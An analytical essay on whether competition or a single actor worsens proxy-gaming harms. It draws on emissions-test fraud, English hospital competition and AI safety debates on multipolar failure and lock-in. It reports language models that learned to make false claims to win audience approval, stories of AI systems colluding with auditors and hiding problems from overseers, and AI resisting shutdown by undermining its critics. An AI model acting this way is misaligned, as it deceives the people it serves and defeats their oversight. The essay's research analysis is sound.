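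Businesses may cluster in places where people look after their cars better, so Bennett and colleagues looked for groups that competition should not affect. Some stations test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a university, so they have no customers to lose. These stations did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Owners of luxury cars are less likely to switch stations, and nearby rivals made little difference to the pass rate of luxury cars either.

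A change in the testing rules provided another check. Inspectors read the car's computer, and a mechanic can clear its record of faults shortly before the test. This also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has rechecked the car since. Cars made from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, but newer cars were allowed only one, which made the trick harder. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for the older cars and by close to zero for the newer ones.

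Competition therefore did harm only where the proxy was easy to fake. In the invented scale of losses above, rivals and bad objectives likewise did far more damage together than separately. New York's stricter rule seems to have removed most of the harm from competition without closing any stations.

New stations responded to rivals more strongly than established stations did. With no rival nearby they were stricter than average, but their pass rate rose about four times as fast with each extra rival. They had little room to lose customers, since 40% of new stations closed in their first year and another 34% in the second. Bennett and colleagues point out that a new station could not offer a low introductory price, so leniency was one of the few ways to attract customers.

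Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates and did not observe it directly, although their comparisons between kinds of car and station make other explanations unlikely. A station with no rival within 0.2 miles may still have one a mile away, so the study compares more competition with less, not with none. Earlier research in California, Mexico and New York estimated that testers fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed, so one extra nearby rival accounts for only a small part of the fraud.

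A single body that ran every test station would have no reason to please drivers, because they could not go elsewhere. Some American states run their own tests. Drivers could still bribe an inspector. Undercover investigations have found this to be fairly rare, but it might become more common if drivers could no longer get the same favour free at another garage.

### Why hospital competition killed in one decade and saved lives in another

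The English National Health Service tried competition between hospitals twice, under different rules. From 1991, local health authorities bought care from public hospitals that competed for their contracts. The authorities negotiated over price and quality but had very little information about quality. The government promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it.

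Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, used these changes to study how competition affected deaths from heart attacks between 1991 and 1999. They used three measures of competition, all related to the number of other hospitals within half an hour's drive. On every measure, hospitals with more competition had higher death rates, and the gap was widest around 1995, when competition peaked. Over the whole period, the extra deaths associated with competition outweighed the lives saved by better medical technology.

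In the journal version of the study, Propper and colleagues also found that competition shortened waiting times. Buyers could see these times, but they could not easily see how well a hospital treated heart attacks. Hospitals under competition seem to have shortened waits while cutting back on care that buyers could not easily see. A health authority choosing between two hospitals with equal waiting times might have picked the one that charged £3,800 for an operation over the one that charged £4,000, without knowing that the cheaper hospital had fewer nurses at night.

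The 2003 version includes the caution that overall quality might have risen even while more heart attack patients died, if hospitals moved money from emergency care to planned operations, for which buyers did shop around. Heart attack patients arrive as emergencies and rarely choose their hospital, so a hospital loses little business by treating them less well.

In 2006 the government tried again. It required general practitioners to offer each patient a choice of five hospitals, and it set a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals could no longer win patients by charging less. It also gave patients information about waiting times and, from 2007, a website showing death rates adjusted for how ill each hospital's patients were.

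Economic theory predicts that fixed prices push rivals to compete on quality, as long as the price is higher than the cost of treating an extra patient. Suppose the government pays a hospital £4,500 for an operation that costs £4,000 at a basic standard. The hospital makes £500 on each extra patient, and can spend some of it on better care to attract more patients. If the price were £3,900, the hospital would lose money on every extra patient, and would do better to discourage patients from coming.

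Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, tested this prediction with records from 162 hospitals. They compared how death rates changed after the reform in areas with many competing hospitals and in areas with few. Any nationwide improvement, such as a new drug, would affect both kinds of area and so wouldn't distort the comparison. Death rates were higher in the more competitive areas before the reform, as in the 1990s, but lower there afterward. Patients in those areas also went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more.

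The two results can both be true because the hospitals competed over different things. In the 1990s a hospital could win a contract with a lower price and shorter waits. After 2006 it had to persuade patients, who paid nothing for treatment and could judge some of its quality. Propper worked on both studies, so the results are unlikely to differ because the researchers had opposite views of markets.

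But fixed prices alone do not explain the improvement, since New York also fixed the price of its emissions tests. In both places, rivals competed on quality as the customer judged it. Patients who choose the hospital with the lower death rate want what the health service wants, but drivers with faulty cars want a pass certificate, and the people who breathe the exhaust don't get to choose the testing station.

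Some specialists think the hospital evidence is weaker than it looks. A comment published by the Health Foundation, a British health charity, objects that the studies relied on routine administrative records and assumed that hospitals identify heart attacks reliably and that the adjusted death rates remove all differences between patients. It adds that the benefit was marginal at best and does not justify a title like "Death by market power". Bevan and Skellern also questioned whether such studies supported the government's later plans to extend competition.

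Results from other countries are mixed. Gaynor and colleagues report that most American studies of hospitals with fixed prices found better care where there was more competition, but one study of Los Angeles found that more competition was associated with more deaths from heart attacks and pneumonia. When hospitals can set their own prices, theory doesn't predict in general whether competition improves care, and the evidence is also mixed.

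The hospital results imply that a single actor can do better or worse than competing ones, depending on what the rivals were competing over. Merging all English hospitals in 1995 would have ended the pressure to cut unseen care to win contracts, but merging them in 2008 would have left patients unable to choose a better hospital.

### Language models trained to win an audience

Nobody has run a comparable natural experiment with AI systems, but El and Zou (2025) ran a simulation in *Moloch's Bargain*. Two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

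For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, each played by another language model with its own invented personality, commented on both messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think.

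Each trained model then competed with its untrained version for the same kind of audience. A third language model checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content. The table shows some of the results for text feedback.

| Job and problem | Model | Problem rate before training | Problem rate after training | Win rate against the untrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3% | 50.5% |
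| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 2.3% | 2.6% | 55.9% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.2% | 53.0% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 54.9% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.8% | 57.5% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% | 52.4% |

El and Zou instructed their models to stay truthful, but harmful content increased after training in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. One trained model, writing a pitch for a watch case, claimed the case was silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another raised the death toll in a report of a bombing from 78 to 80.

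The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. That is a large relative increase from a fairly low starting rate. On the same task, Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell by more than a quarter. In sales, Qwen gained almost no popularity but misrepresented products about 40% more often.

El and Zou also showed 925 pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of cases. This suggests the simulated audience was a fair guide to which sales pitches people prefer. They did not run this test for elections or social media.

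The paper presents its results as an effect of market competition, but its experiment does not separate the effects of competition from those of seeking approval. The competitors during training were two drafts by the same model. Neither had money or customers to lose, and the model learned from whichever draft won. A monopoly could do the same by testing two versions of an advertisement on its own customers and training its AI on the one they preferred. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a bad objective does damage by itself, which Gao and colleagues' work on reward models also supports.

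An experiment on rivalry would need two groups of models with the same audience and the same measure of approval. In one group, each model would compete for sales with a rival that also adapts. In the other, buyers could only buy from the model or buy nothing. If false claims increased more in the group with rivals, competition would be adding to the increase caused by the measure alone.

Competition would probably add to the failure, though perhaps more through the decision to train than through the training itself. A monopoly loses a sale only when the customer buys nothing, while a company with a rival also loses customers who choose the other product. The company with a rival therefore has more to gain from a persuasive model and more reason to ignore its occasional lies. El and Zou note that the public usually bears the harm from such lies, unless a court holds the company liable.

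### When customers can punish the cheat

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats competition as a major force for human progress, since rival firms have lowered the cost of an ever-growing variety of products, and rivalry in science tends to favour true or useful ideas. It warns that competition may stop serving what people value once AI systems can run economies and governments without much human involvement.

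Some evidence suggests that competition also reduces misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023), on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that firms do worse in their markets after misconduct, but that the effect is significant only for firms under competitive pressure. These firms also tended to spend more on safety, have lower injury rates, and tie executives' pay to environmental and social goals. These correlations do not prove that competition made firms safer, but they do not fit the idea that rivalry always makes firms cut whatever they can.

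These findings are compatible with the emissions study if the misconduct harms different people in each case. A firm that sells dangerous toys harms its own customers, who can buy from someone else when they find out, whereas a testing station that passes a polluting car helps its customer and harms strangers. Competition gives firms a reason to avoid harming their customers and a reason to help them even when that harms strangers. Both reasons are weaker for a monopoly.

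In Thanassoulis's theoretical model of firms' ethical choices, a market with many small competitors need not be prone to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing in a niche, or if the ethical question provokes an emotional reaction.

A flattering chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the person it pleases today may be the person it harms a year later. Competition favours the flattering version as long as users judge by how a conversation feels. If they learn of the harm from experience, or from a published comparison of how chatbots' advice turned out, they can switch to a better one. A single developer would be under less pressure to flatter users, but users who discovered the harm would have no other chatbot to switch to.

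## Whether competition could do the damage if every AI system were aligned

Alexander's fish farmers ruin their lake even though every piece of equipment does what its owner wants, so competition can do some damage without any faulty system. It is harder to say whether competition could ruin a whole civilization in which every company had an AI system that served it faithfully. The fullest debate about this took place in 2021, in the comments under Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

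### The Production Web

In the first version of Critch's story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and several companies turn it into "management assistant" software. The software studies a firm's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Soon it manages the staff directly and settles their conflicts. Firms that don't automate start to fall behind. The most automated firms close deals faster, so they trade more and more with each other, and robot factories that can build almost anything join them. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

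At first people do very well. The web sells them goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to bring a legal case against it, because competition cases mainly depend on showing that consumers are worse off. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail. The directors can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, and humanity dies out. Later writers call the slow loss of control in such stories gradual disempowerment.

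Critch then retells the story with the parts rearranged. In the second version, companies automate engineers before managers. In the third, the banks automate themselves and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the web's business, and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. The fourth version takes little more than a year. Software organizations with no human managers trade in a digital currency, give people free houses, and then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. All four versions end with human extinction.

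### A process that continues whoever carries it out

Critch calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to continue even if someone interrupts it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who carries out which step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them stops, the others walk on and he catches up. The group still arrives even if the person in front changes several times. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to stop him alone.

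In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, which Critch describes as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course. A company that slows down to consult its human directors loses business to one that doesn't, so the average company gets faster even if many directors would prefer otherwise. Shutting down or repairing one company's AI has little effect because a competitor takes over its work.

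Critch offers two descriptions of the same disaster. In the first, many agents together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part and none bearing the main responsibility. In the second, competitive pressure gradually excluded people from controlling the world and then from living in it. The first description suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. Critch thinks both remedies are valuable and arguably necessary.

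Merging all the companies would break the control loop, because no slow company would be left to lose business to a fast one. But Critch is sure that a single actor could also cover the Earth with factories, so on his account competition is not strictly necessary for this kind of disaster. He thinks only that the disaster might be more likely with several powers, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest.

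### The objection that the systems were misaligned

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, did not see why the story needed more than one company. She saw the management assistants' failure to serve their owners as the ordinary problem of a single misaligned system. She could think of two problems that having several systems would add. Systems that faithfully serve different users might ruin something the users all share, or aligned systems might have to compete with unaligned ones already in use. She did not think the story was about either.

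Christiano made the same objection in more detail. He asked why a company would aim to maximize production if its systems were trying to benefit its shareholders. He argued that a company with an aligned system would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but its shareholders would still receive the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, its systems would work as hard to secure them as other systems worked to secure electricity. An aligned chief executive who saw where things were heading would tell the directors.

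Critch's Production Web story gives Christiano some support. Critch writes that the companies' true objectives are large, opaque networks that developers tuned during the early software boom to yield productive business practices. Such practices are a proxy for what the owners want. The story as first told includes both competition and bad objectives, so the damage in it does not help to choose between them as explanations.

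Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that small shortfalls compound. He compared 1 with 0.9999, each multiplied by itself a million times. The first stays at 1, while the second falls to about 0.37 after ten thousand multiplications and is practically zero after a million. If each act of delegation kept 99.99% of what people wanted, a long enough chain would keep almost nothing. The comparison assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way. Critch acknowledged that a system close enough to perfect alignment might correct itself, but he doubted that this would happen reliably.

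He then explained how a company could lose its alignment without anyone intending it. At first, the directors meet regularly with the company's automated chief executive to correct its course, in what he called "alignment check-ins". These meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the directors tell the system to hold fewer of them, even if it warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can stop alone without falling behind. The boards end up losing control of their companies even though they agreed to every step.

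Christiano was not persuaded. To him, a system that keeps its directors happy from one decision to the next, while drifting further from what they really want, was a standard example of misalignment. He would also expect this outcome if developers used present methods in that setting and made no progress on alignment. He compared the system to someone who takes your belongings and returns them only if you check every day, and who is untrustworthy even if you have no time to check.

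### How much of this is about the word

Part of the dispute between Critch and Christiano is about wording, since they could agree on everything that happens in this boardroom and still disagree about what to call the system. Critch said he would have called the companies "imperfectly aligned", but he was willing to use Christiano's word.

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its employer wants. Suppose the directors of a water company stop meeting, and its AI chief executive sells a reservoir they would have wanted to keep. If the AI had no way of knowing this, it made a mistake but may still have been intent-aligned. If it could predict that they would refuse, and sold the reservoir because nobody was going to ask, it was misaligned. Christiano similarly called the systems in his own story of AI failure misaligned because they did things they could easily tell their operators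 did not want.

In both cases, the directors stopped meeting because of competition. In the first case, even a faithful system needs the meetings, so the rivalry that ended them is a real cause of the loss. In the second, a faithful system would have kept the reservoir without any meeting.

How often the first case would arise is an empirical question. One commenter suggested that the disagreement might come down to how much work the check-ins take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and Critch's description fits. If each check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the system was badly misaligned from the start. The commenter guessed that Christiano expects check-ins to get much harder as AI becomes more capable, while Critch expects them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a company with rivals.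 Neither Christiano nor Critch had evidence on this, and no automated chief executives existed in 2021.

Another commenter pointed out that raising a company's share price is different from serving its shareholders. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where its shareholders live, or by ruining a competitor whose shares they also own. This is the first of the two ways Kosoy had in mind, and it works like the fish farmers' lake. Even if every company had a system that did exactly what the company asked, together the companies might still use up the air.

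Christiano accepted that aligned systems are not automatically good at bargaining, but he expected them to want an agreement because the outcome without one would be terrible for their owners too. Kosoy added that people with an aligned system could ask it to design more cooperative systems, and that even uncooperative systems would have a reason to change themselves if they thought their rivals might do the same. She still wanted more research on the question. By then the argument had moved from whether competition can hurt people who have aligned systems to how much it would hurt them.

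### How quickly the careful lose ground

Critch's deeper worry was that organizations that only try to acquire more resources tend to beat those with other goals, such as good relationships between parents and children. Every resource a family spends on its children is one it does not invest. Christiano agreed about the direction of the effect but thought it extremely slow. In his example, the average person saves 99% of what they earn and one person saves only 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

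He gave no calculation, and a simple one gives a smaller loss. Suppose wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. The 95% saver's wealth then grows 95/99 as fast as the average, so when the economy has grown by a factor $G$, that person's wealth has grown by $G^{95/99}$. The share has changed by a factor of

$$\frac{G^{95/99}}{G} = G^{-4/99} = 10{,}000^{-0.0404} \approx 0.69$$

The person keeps 69% of the original share, so the loss is 31% instead of about 50%. To lose half, this person would have to save about 91.5%, or the economy would have to grow by a factor of about 28 million. The table applies the same formula to people who save less.

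| Saving rate (average 99%) | Share of the economy, compared with the start | Own wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.69 | about 6,900 times |
| 90% | 0.43 | about 4,300 times |
| 80% | 0.17 | about 1,700 times |
| 50% | 0.01 | about 105 times |

On this reading Christiano overstated the effect, and his point is stronger than he made it. But the result depends on whether the 5% is a share of income or of wealth. If people spend 5% of their wealth each year and the average person spends 1%, the speed of growth matters. Their share of total wealth falls by half if the economy grows by about 73% a year, which is close to Christiano's figure. If the economy grows by 10% a year, the 10,000-fold growth takes 97 years and their share falls to about 2% of its starting value.

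Even the person who saves half of their income ends up about a hundred times richer, so a smaller share need not mean a worse life. A smaller share becomes dangerous if those with larger shares can take what the others have. Christiano thought competition would most obviously do harm in this way, through insecure property rights or war between blocs that save at different rates. He also noted that ordinary taxes move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save little.

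Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he disagreed about the early years, when several powers are racing to develop AI. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group emerges that puts efficient business first. It makes A more productive through advantages that add up over time, but each is too small to bring the leaders of A and B together to regulate the group. When A begins to threaten B, A's leaders are too weak to restrain the group, and B lets a similar group of its own grow. In this scenario the AI systems serve their users faithfully, but the users have stopped caring about humanity's survival.

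The same formula shows how both men could be right. Suppose caution halves a country's growth rate while the rest of the world grows 100-fold. The country grows only tenfold, so its share falls to a tenth of what it was. If caution then slows growth much less, so that the country loses only the same fraction of its share as the 95% saver does over the next 10,000-fold growth, it ends with about 7% of its original share. Nearly all of the loss comes from the early period. Critch described how such an advantage might arise but put no number on it, so we can't tell from the exchange whether caution would reduce a country's growth rate by half or by a hundredth.

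Christiano also asked why the efficient group would win against people who care about human flourishing but still invest for the future. Critch answered that the easiest way for those people to gain influence would often be to copy the group or invest in it. Such groups would then become more common, and they would cooperate well because they share a simple goal. Christiano gave the example of American and Chinese manufacturers of the same product. If they shared their methods, they might well outgrow other industries. But an American firm that gave its methods away would do worse than one that sold them, and the United States would also want it to sell them. He saw no reason why production-minded firms would cooperate more than their home countries would. Critch suggested that companies that could negotiate quickly enough might agree to charge each other less when both gained from it, but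 the two did not resolve the point.

Another reader objected that Critch's scenarios assume too much efficiency. In them, a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change at once, but in reality big companies can survive for years without being efficient, and customers sometimes revolt. A monopoly would have even more room for inefficiency, and it would have no competitors to lose market share to.

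### Whether governments would let it happen

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-term effects of AI, doubted that the world's main powers would let competition cause human extinction. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined annual output of more than $40 trillion and China had more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons, and they have avoided a nuclear war. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming disaster, the leaders would know that they were about to die too. There are few enough of them to negotiate, and they are rich enough to pay a large alignment tax and stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman thought this might change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers before anyone could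 stop them.

Shulman nonetheless saw competition as the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. A company that distrusts its software but fears its rivals will let the software act unsupervised sooner than it would like. On this view, competition is dangerous because the systems have bad objectives, and reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. A single actor could keep the same faulty system under close supervision, although it might also relax that supervision for convenience.

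Critch put at least a 10% probability on a race to the bottom this century, in which two or more cultures give up control over their technology step by step until humanity dies out against its will. He gave at most about 3% to a single power taking over the world. He had lowered both estimates a good deal over the previous three years, which he credited to more open discussion among computer scientists and to government pressure on technology companies. The 3% covers only how likely such a takeover is, not how well a single actor would look after human values once it had power.

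In December of the same year, Christiano guessed on AXRP that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment failed as badly as possible, he would expect to lose close to everything. Comparing his guess with Critch's cannot settle which cause matters more, because a race between powers with badly aligned systems would count towards both.

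War may be the best candidate for a disaster that competition could cause even if every AI system were aligned. In Critch's "Flash War", two countries build AI systems to watch each other's weapons and set them to retaliate with full force. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that never happened, and the war kills everyone. The outcome would be the same if human officers read the reports and had orders to retaliate. The false alarm could kill everyone only because the two countries were deterring each other with annihilation, although, as Critch says, one could also call the war an accident and make the detectors more reliable. A world government with no enemy would have no reason to build such a system.

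One commenter proposed a scenario in which AI systems mostly serve their leaders faithfully but are worse at military bargaining than the leaders think. The systems make hair-trigger threats, explain them in good faith, and convince the leaders that the threats are safe. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irrevocably hand so much power to such incompetent systems, or that systems trusted with nuclear weapons would be so bad at forecasting the danger. The commenter replied that leaders have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before, and might assume that a system better than them at most things is also better at military bargaining. In this scenario, disaster requires rivals and a serious lack of competence, but not a system that works against its owner.

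### A story in which society copes better

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier. In it, AI systems learn to make sure that nobody ever reports a problem. Christiano found Critch's post similar in many ways, but he put the fault in each individual machine, and the society in his story reacts much more sensibly than the one in Critch's.

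Early on, AI systems cause some alarm. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never happened. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it still look good. People respond by penalizing any system whose fraud comes to light later, adding satellites and cameras, and auditing the auditors. When drones begin to steal, kidnap and extort, new regulations make it possible to trace each attack to someone who must pay for it. Countries sign treaties against the worst abuses, and the treaties seem to work, because nobody is dying.

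None of this weakens the United States' competitive position much. Its government can tell which proposals would weaken it, and strongly prefers the others. Watchdog systems also give useful warnings for some time. But a watchdog trained to find frightening stories will always find one, and people gradually lose the ability to tell the true stories from the false ones. They can ask an auditor that always reports that everything is fine, or a sceptical one that always reports a problem it cannot explain. Meanwhile, people are healthier, happier and better educated by every measure they have.

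The repairs eventually fail for lack of better measures. Christiano explained in the comments that every machine in the story is misaligned. Each one seeks and achieves whatever people will judge to be good in hindsight. The story contains no helpful machines whose interactions thwart them. One of Critch's readers took the story as a counterexample to the hope that reduced competitive pressure and constant oversight could keep slightly faulty systems in check, since its society tries something like that and succeeds only for a while.

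Competition still limits the options, because no country dares to stop the machines on its own. A reader asked whether AI negotiators might arrange an international halt while people still understood the machines. Christiano thought this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. He also listed a strong and competent world government among the things that could have prevented it, along with better alignment methods and more far-sighted leaders.

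Shah reviewed the two stories for his newsletter and found them quite similar and both fairly plausible. He thought poor coordination and poor alignment each made them much more plausible, and he would no longer find them very plausible if people eliminated either fault or made it much less severe. Critch agreed. This matches the case above, on the invented scale of losses, where the loss is 90 with both faults and no more than 20 with either one alone. A judgment about how plausible a story sounds is weak evidence of how large a loss would be, but Shah and Critch agreed on it despite having argued for different priorities.

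Shah and Critch disagreed about which problem researchers should work on. Shah guessed that technical work on intent alignment would help a little more, while Critch wanted more people working on cooperation because so few were. Both thought a researcher's own interest in one problem or the other mattered more than this difference.

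## Whether a single actor would notice the damage and reverse it

When a police force dismisses true reports to improve its figures, a later chief can reopen the files and change how officers count crimes. Christiano's scenario is a catastrophe because nobody corrects the problem in time. A single actor would feel less pressure to keep a bad system running, but it might also take longer to discover that the system was bad.

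### The timing condition

Measure three periods, starting when a proxy begins to do more harm than good. $N$ is the time until the people in charge notice the harm and accept that it is real. $F$ is the further time they need to fix it. $L$ is the time until lock-in, measured from the same start as $N$. The repair succeeds if

$$N + F < L$$

The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | Years to notice | Years to fix | Years to lock-in | Years to spare |
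|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Rivals rush to hand over more decisions | 4 | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| No rivals, so nobody to compare with | 9 | 3 | 10 | −2 |
| No rivals and no hurry | 9 | 3 | 15 | 3 |

Competitors can prevent an actor from reversing the damage by bringing lock-in forward, but an actor without competitors may not notice the damage in time. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, so it is unclear which is larger. Competition may also slow the reversal, because rival states have to negotiate before any of them dares to stop.

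The three periods also depend on how fast the world is changing. Clarke thinks that faster change makes people more likely to notice a problem but less likely to fix it, because institutions move slowly even when they are alarmed. Climate change might have provoked a stronger response if its effects had come sooner. Suppose AI makes both the damage and the signs of it arrive $k$ times faster, while repairs still take 3 years. The starting case then succeeds only if $4/k + 3 < 10/k$, which requires $k < 2$. Clarke reports that Christiano once expected a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In a discussion of his 2019 essay, Christiano also guessed that an outright machine takeover might follow within about a year of things going seriously wrong. If he is right, a three-year repair has to begin well before the problem is obvious.

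### Which causes of lock-in need rivals

Three of Clarke's five causes of lock-in (collective action, regulatory capture and genuine ambiguity) would delay the repair. The other two, dependency and opposition by the AI systems, could then make the loss permanent.

The fish farmers had a collective action problem, and most of that problem disappears without rivals. Some of it may remain inside a world government, because parties could still compete for re-election, which Clarke lists among the short-term goals that push people towards such AI systems. A party that switched one off would have to explain to voters why the measured results had got worse.

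Regulatory capture happens when people who profit from a system block attempts to restrain it. Clarke's examples are Facebook, which spent $17 million on lobbying while the American government was considering new rules in 2019, and five oil companies that spent €251 million lobbying the European Union from 2010. A monopoly would have at least as much profit to protect. If a world government ran the AI itself, no company would need to capture the regulator, but the same officials would probably both run the system and judge it.

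Even without competitors, it can be unclear whether life is going well. AI systems raise the figures people use to judge this, so anyone who says all is well has evidence, while anyone who disagrees has only a vague sense that something is missing. In the police example with logarithms, the proxy was still rising slightly while true value collapsed. Clarke adds that AI-written misinformation could make agreement harder even if it convinces nobody, because it splits the attention of people trying to understand the problem.

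To explain dependency, Clarke imagines research showing that electricity will eventually make the future worse. People would probably look for ways to modify the grid, and some would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. If AI did the work of doctors and lawyers, society would close most medical and law schools to save money, and after a generation few people could take the work back. A health service without competitors would have the same reason to close medical schools, although it could more easily afford to keep a few open.

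Depending on AI can also weaken an actor's ability to notice the damage. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* gives the example of hospitals where AI reads the scans. Junior radiologists learn from the AI's annotations, while senior ones lose practice and catch fewer of the errors the AI misses. The radiologists confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI then learns from their confirmations. This could happen without competition, even in a country with only one hospital.

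The last cause is opposition by the AI systems, which Clarke divides into two kinds. First, a system may make people less able or less willing to see the problem. For example, an AI police service that has to minimize complaints by the end of each day might better protect people who do not complain. Second, a more general system might resist openly, for example by cutting funding for research into better AI or undermining the leaders of the campaign against it. It would resist because being shut down would lower its score, a reason that does not depend on the actor having rivals.

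In his newsletter summary of Clarke's essay, Shah wrote that he expected lock-in mainly because of dependency and opposition, and that the other three causes mattered less. If he is right, removing competition would mostly remove one of the weaker causes. This is one researcher's judgment in a short comment, but it fits Clarke's distinction between delay and permanence.

### The Māori chiefs and the guns

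Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. British traders offered guns and metal tools for land. Each tribe was better off accepting, because the Musket Wars devastated tribes that had no guns, but together the tribes ended up worse off. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and as the British gained land, more settlers came.

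Few people could have been sure at the time that this was a disaster. Trade made the Māori richer at first, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi, knowing it would bring more British settlers. Later the settlers broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more land under an 1863 act, and fought wars against Māori who resisted. By 1872 the British had a large influence on the country's future.

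Suppose that one Māori king had ruled all the tribes from the start. The tribes would not have needed guns to protect themselves from each other, and the king could have held out for a much better price for land. He would probably have sold less of it, more slowly. But metal tools would still have been useful, the early gains from trade would still have looked good, and the British would still have wanted the land. With no enemies at home, the king might even have bought fewer guns and been weaker when the settlers turned to force.

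In this parallel, the British represent the AI systems. The tribes sold so much so cheaply because they were rivals. The loss became permanent because the British had their own aims and grew strong enough to defeat any attempt to reverse the sales. Shah called the example a surprisingly good fit.

### What a single actor could do with more time

Some proxy failures are obvious immediately. A critic of Christiano's scenario recalled how the mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to plan his own diet, applying a method he had invented for finding the best combination of many quantities. He meant to eat whatever the computer recommended, but its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts, he went back to a common-sense diet.

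The critic concluded that people try a new method on everything and soon discover where it fails. Dantzig's case was unusually easy, since he set the objective himself and would have had to drink the vinegar. Another reader pointed out that early algorithms only made recommendations, which people could ignore. The systems in Christiano's scenario act on their own, and their mistakes are harder to see.

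A single actor's main advantage in harder cases is having resources to spare. A sole developer with a comfortable income could pay for follow-up interviews with chatbot users that a company with thin margins could not afford. It could also pay outsiders to search for faults, and it could keep people trained in work that machines now do.

A single actor can also stop using AI, which no country in Christiano's 2021 story dared to do alone. Suppose stopping would cut output by a third for five years. A government with a hostile neighbour might consider that suicidal, but a world government could still choose to stop, though its citizens would be poorer and angrier.

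The actor's AI systems might also help repair the damage. One reader of Christiano's 2019 essay argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI, and would reverse damage such as the manipulation of social media users by systems that maximize clicks. People who had already lost the power to do this would go on to lose almost all control. On this view, partial control would not last long, leaving little time for the slow decline in Christiano's scenario.

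According to one reply, the weak point of this argument is that a roughly aligned system might aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment. The method works if people can check the system's proposals, but in that case supervising AI was never the hardest part of the problem. Even so, according to the reply, one roughly aligned system somewhat smarter than people might be enough to begin a series of improvements in which each generation helps align the next.

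Competition limits how carefully a company can check proposed improvements. A company that spent a year testing each one would lose its customers to a competitor that spent a week. A sole developer could take the year, but the extra time would help only if its testers had some way to recognize a good proposal. A tester who relies on users' thumbs-up ratings learns little more in a year than in a week.

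Christiano thought people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he expected the most realistic failures to be near misses. That makes the extra time more valuable, because a few more years could be enough to prevent such a failure.

### Whether anything locks in unless the AI seeks power

The strongest case for optimism came from a commenter in a later online discussion of how AI could cause a catastrophe. The commenter went through Clarke's five causes and argued that none could lead to a permanent catastrophe from misaligned AI unless AI systems sought power for themselves. Collective action problems and disagreements already exist, and the commenter saw no reason why they should be much worse in a few hundred years unless the machines make them so. If company bosses capture the regulators and pursue bad aims, the fault lies with the bosses' values, and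 aligning the AI with them would not help.

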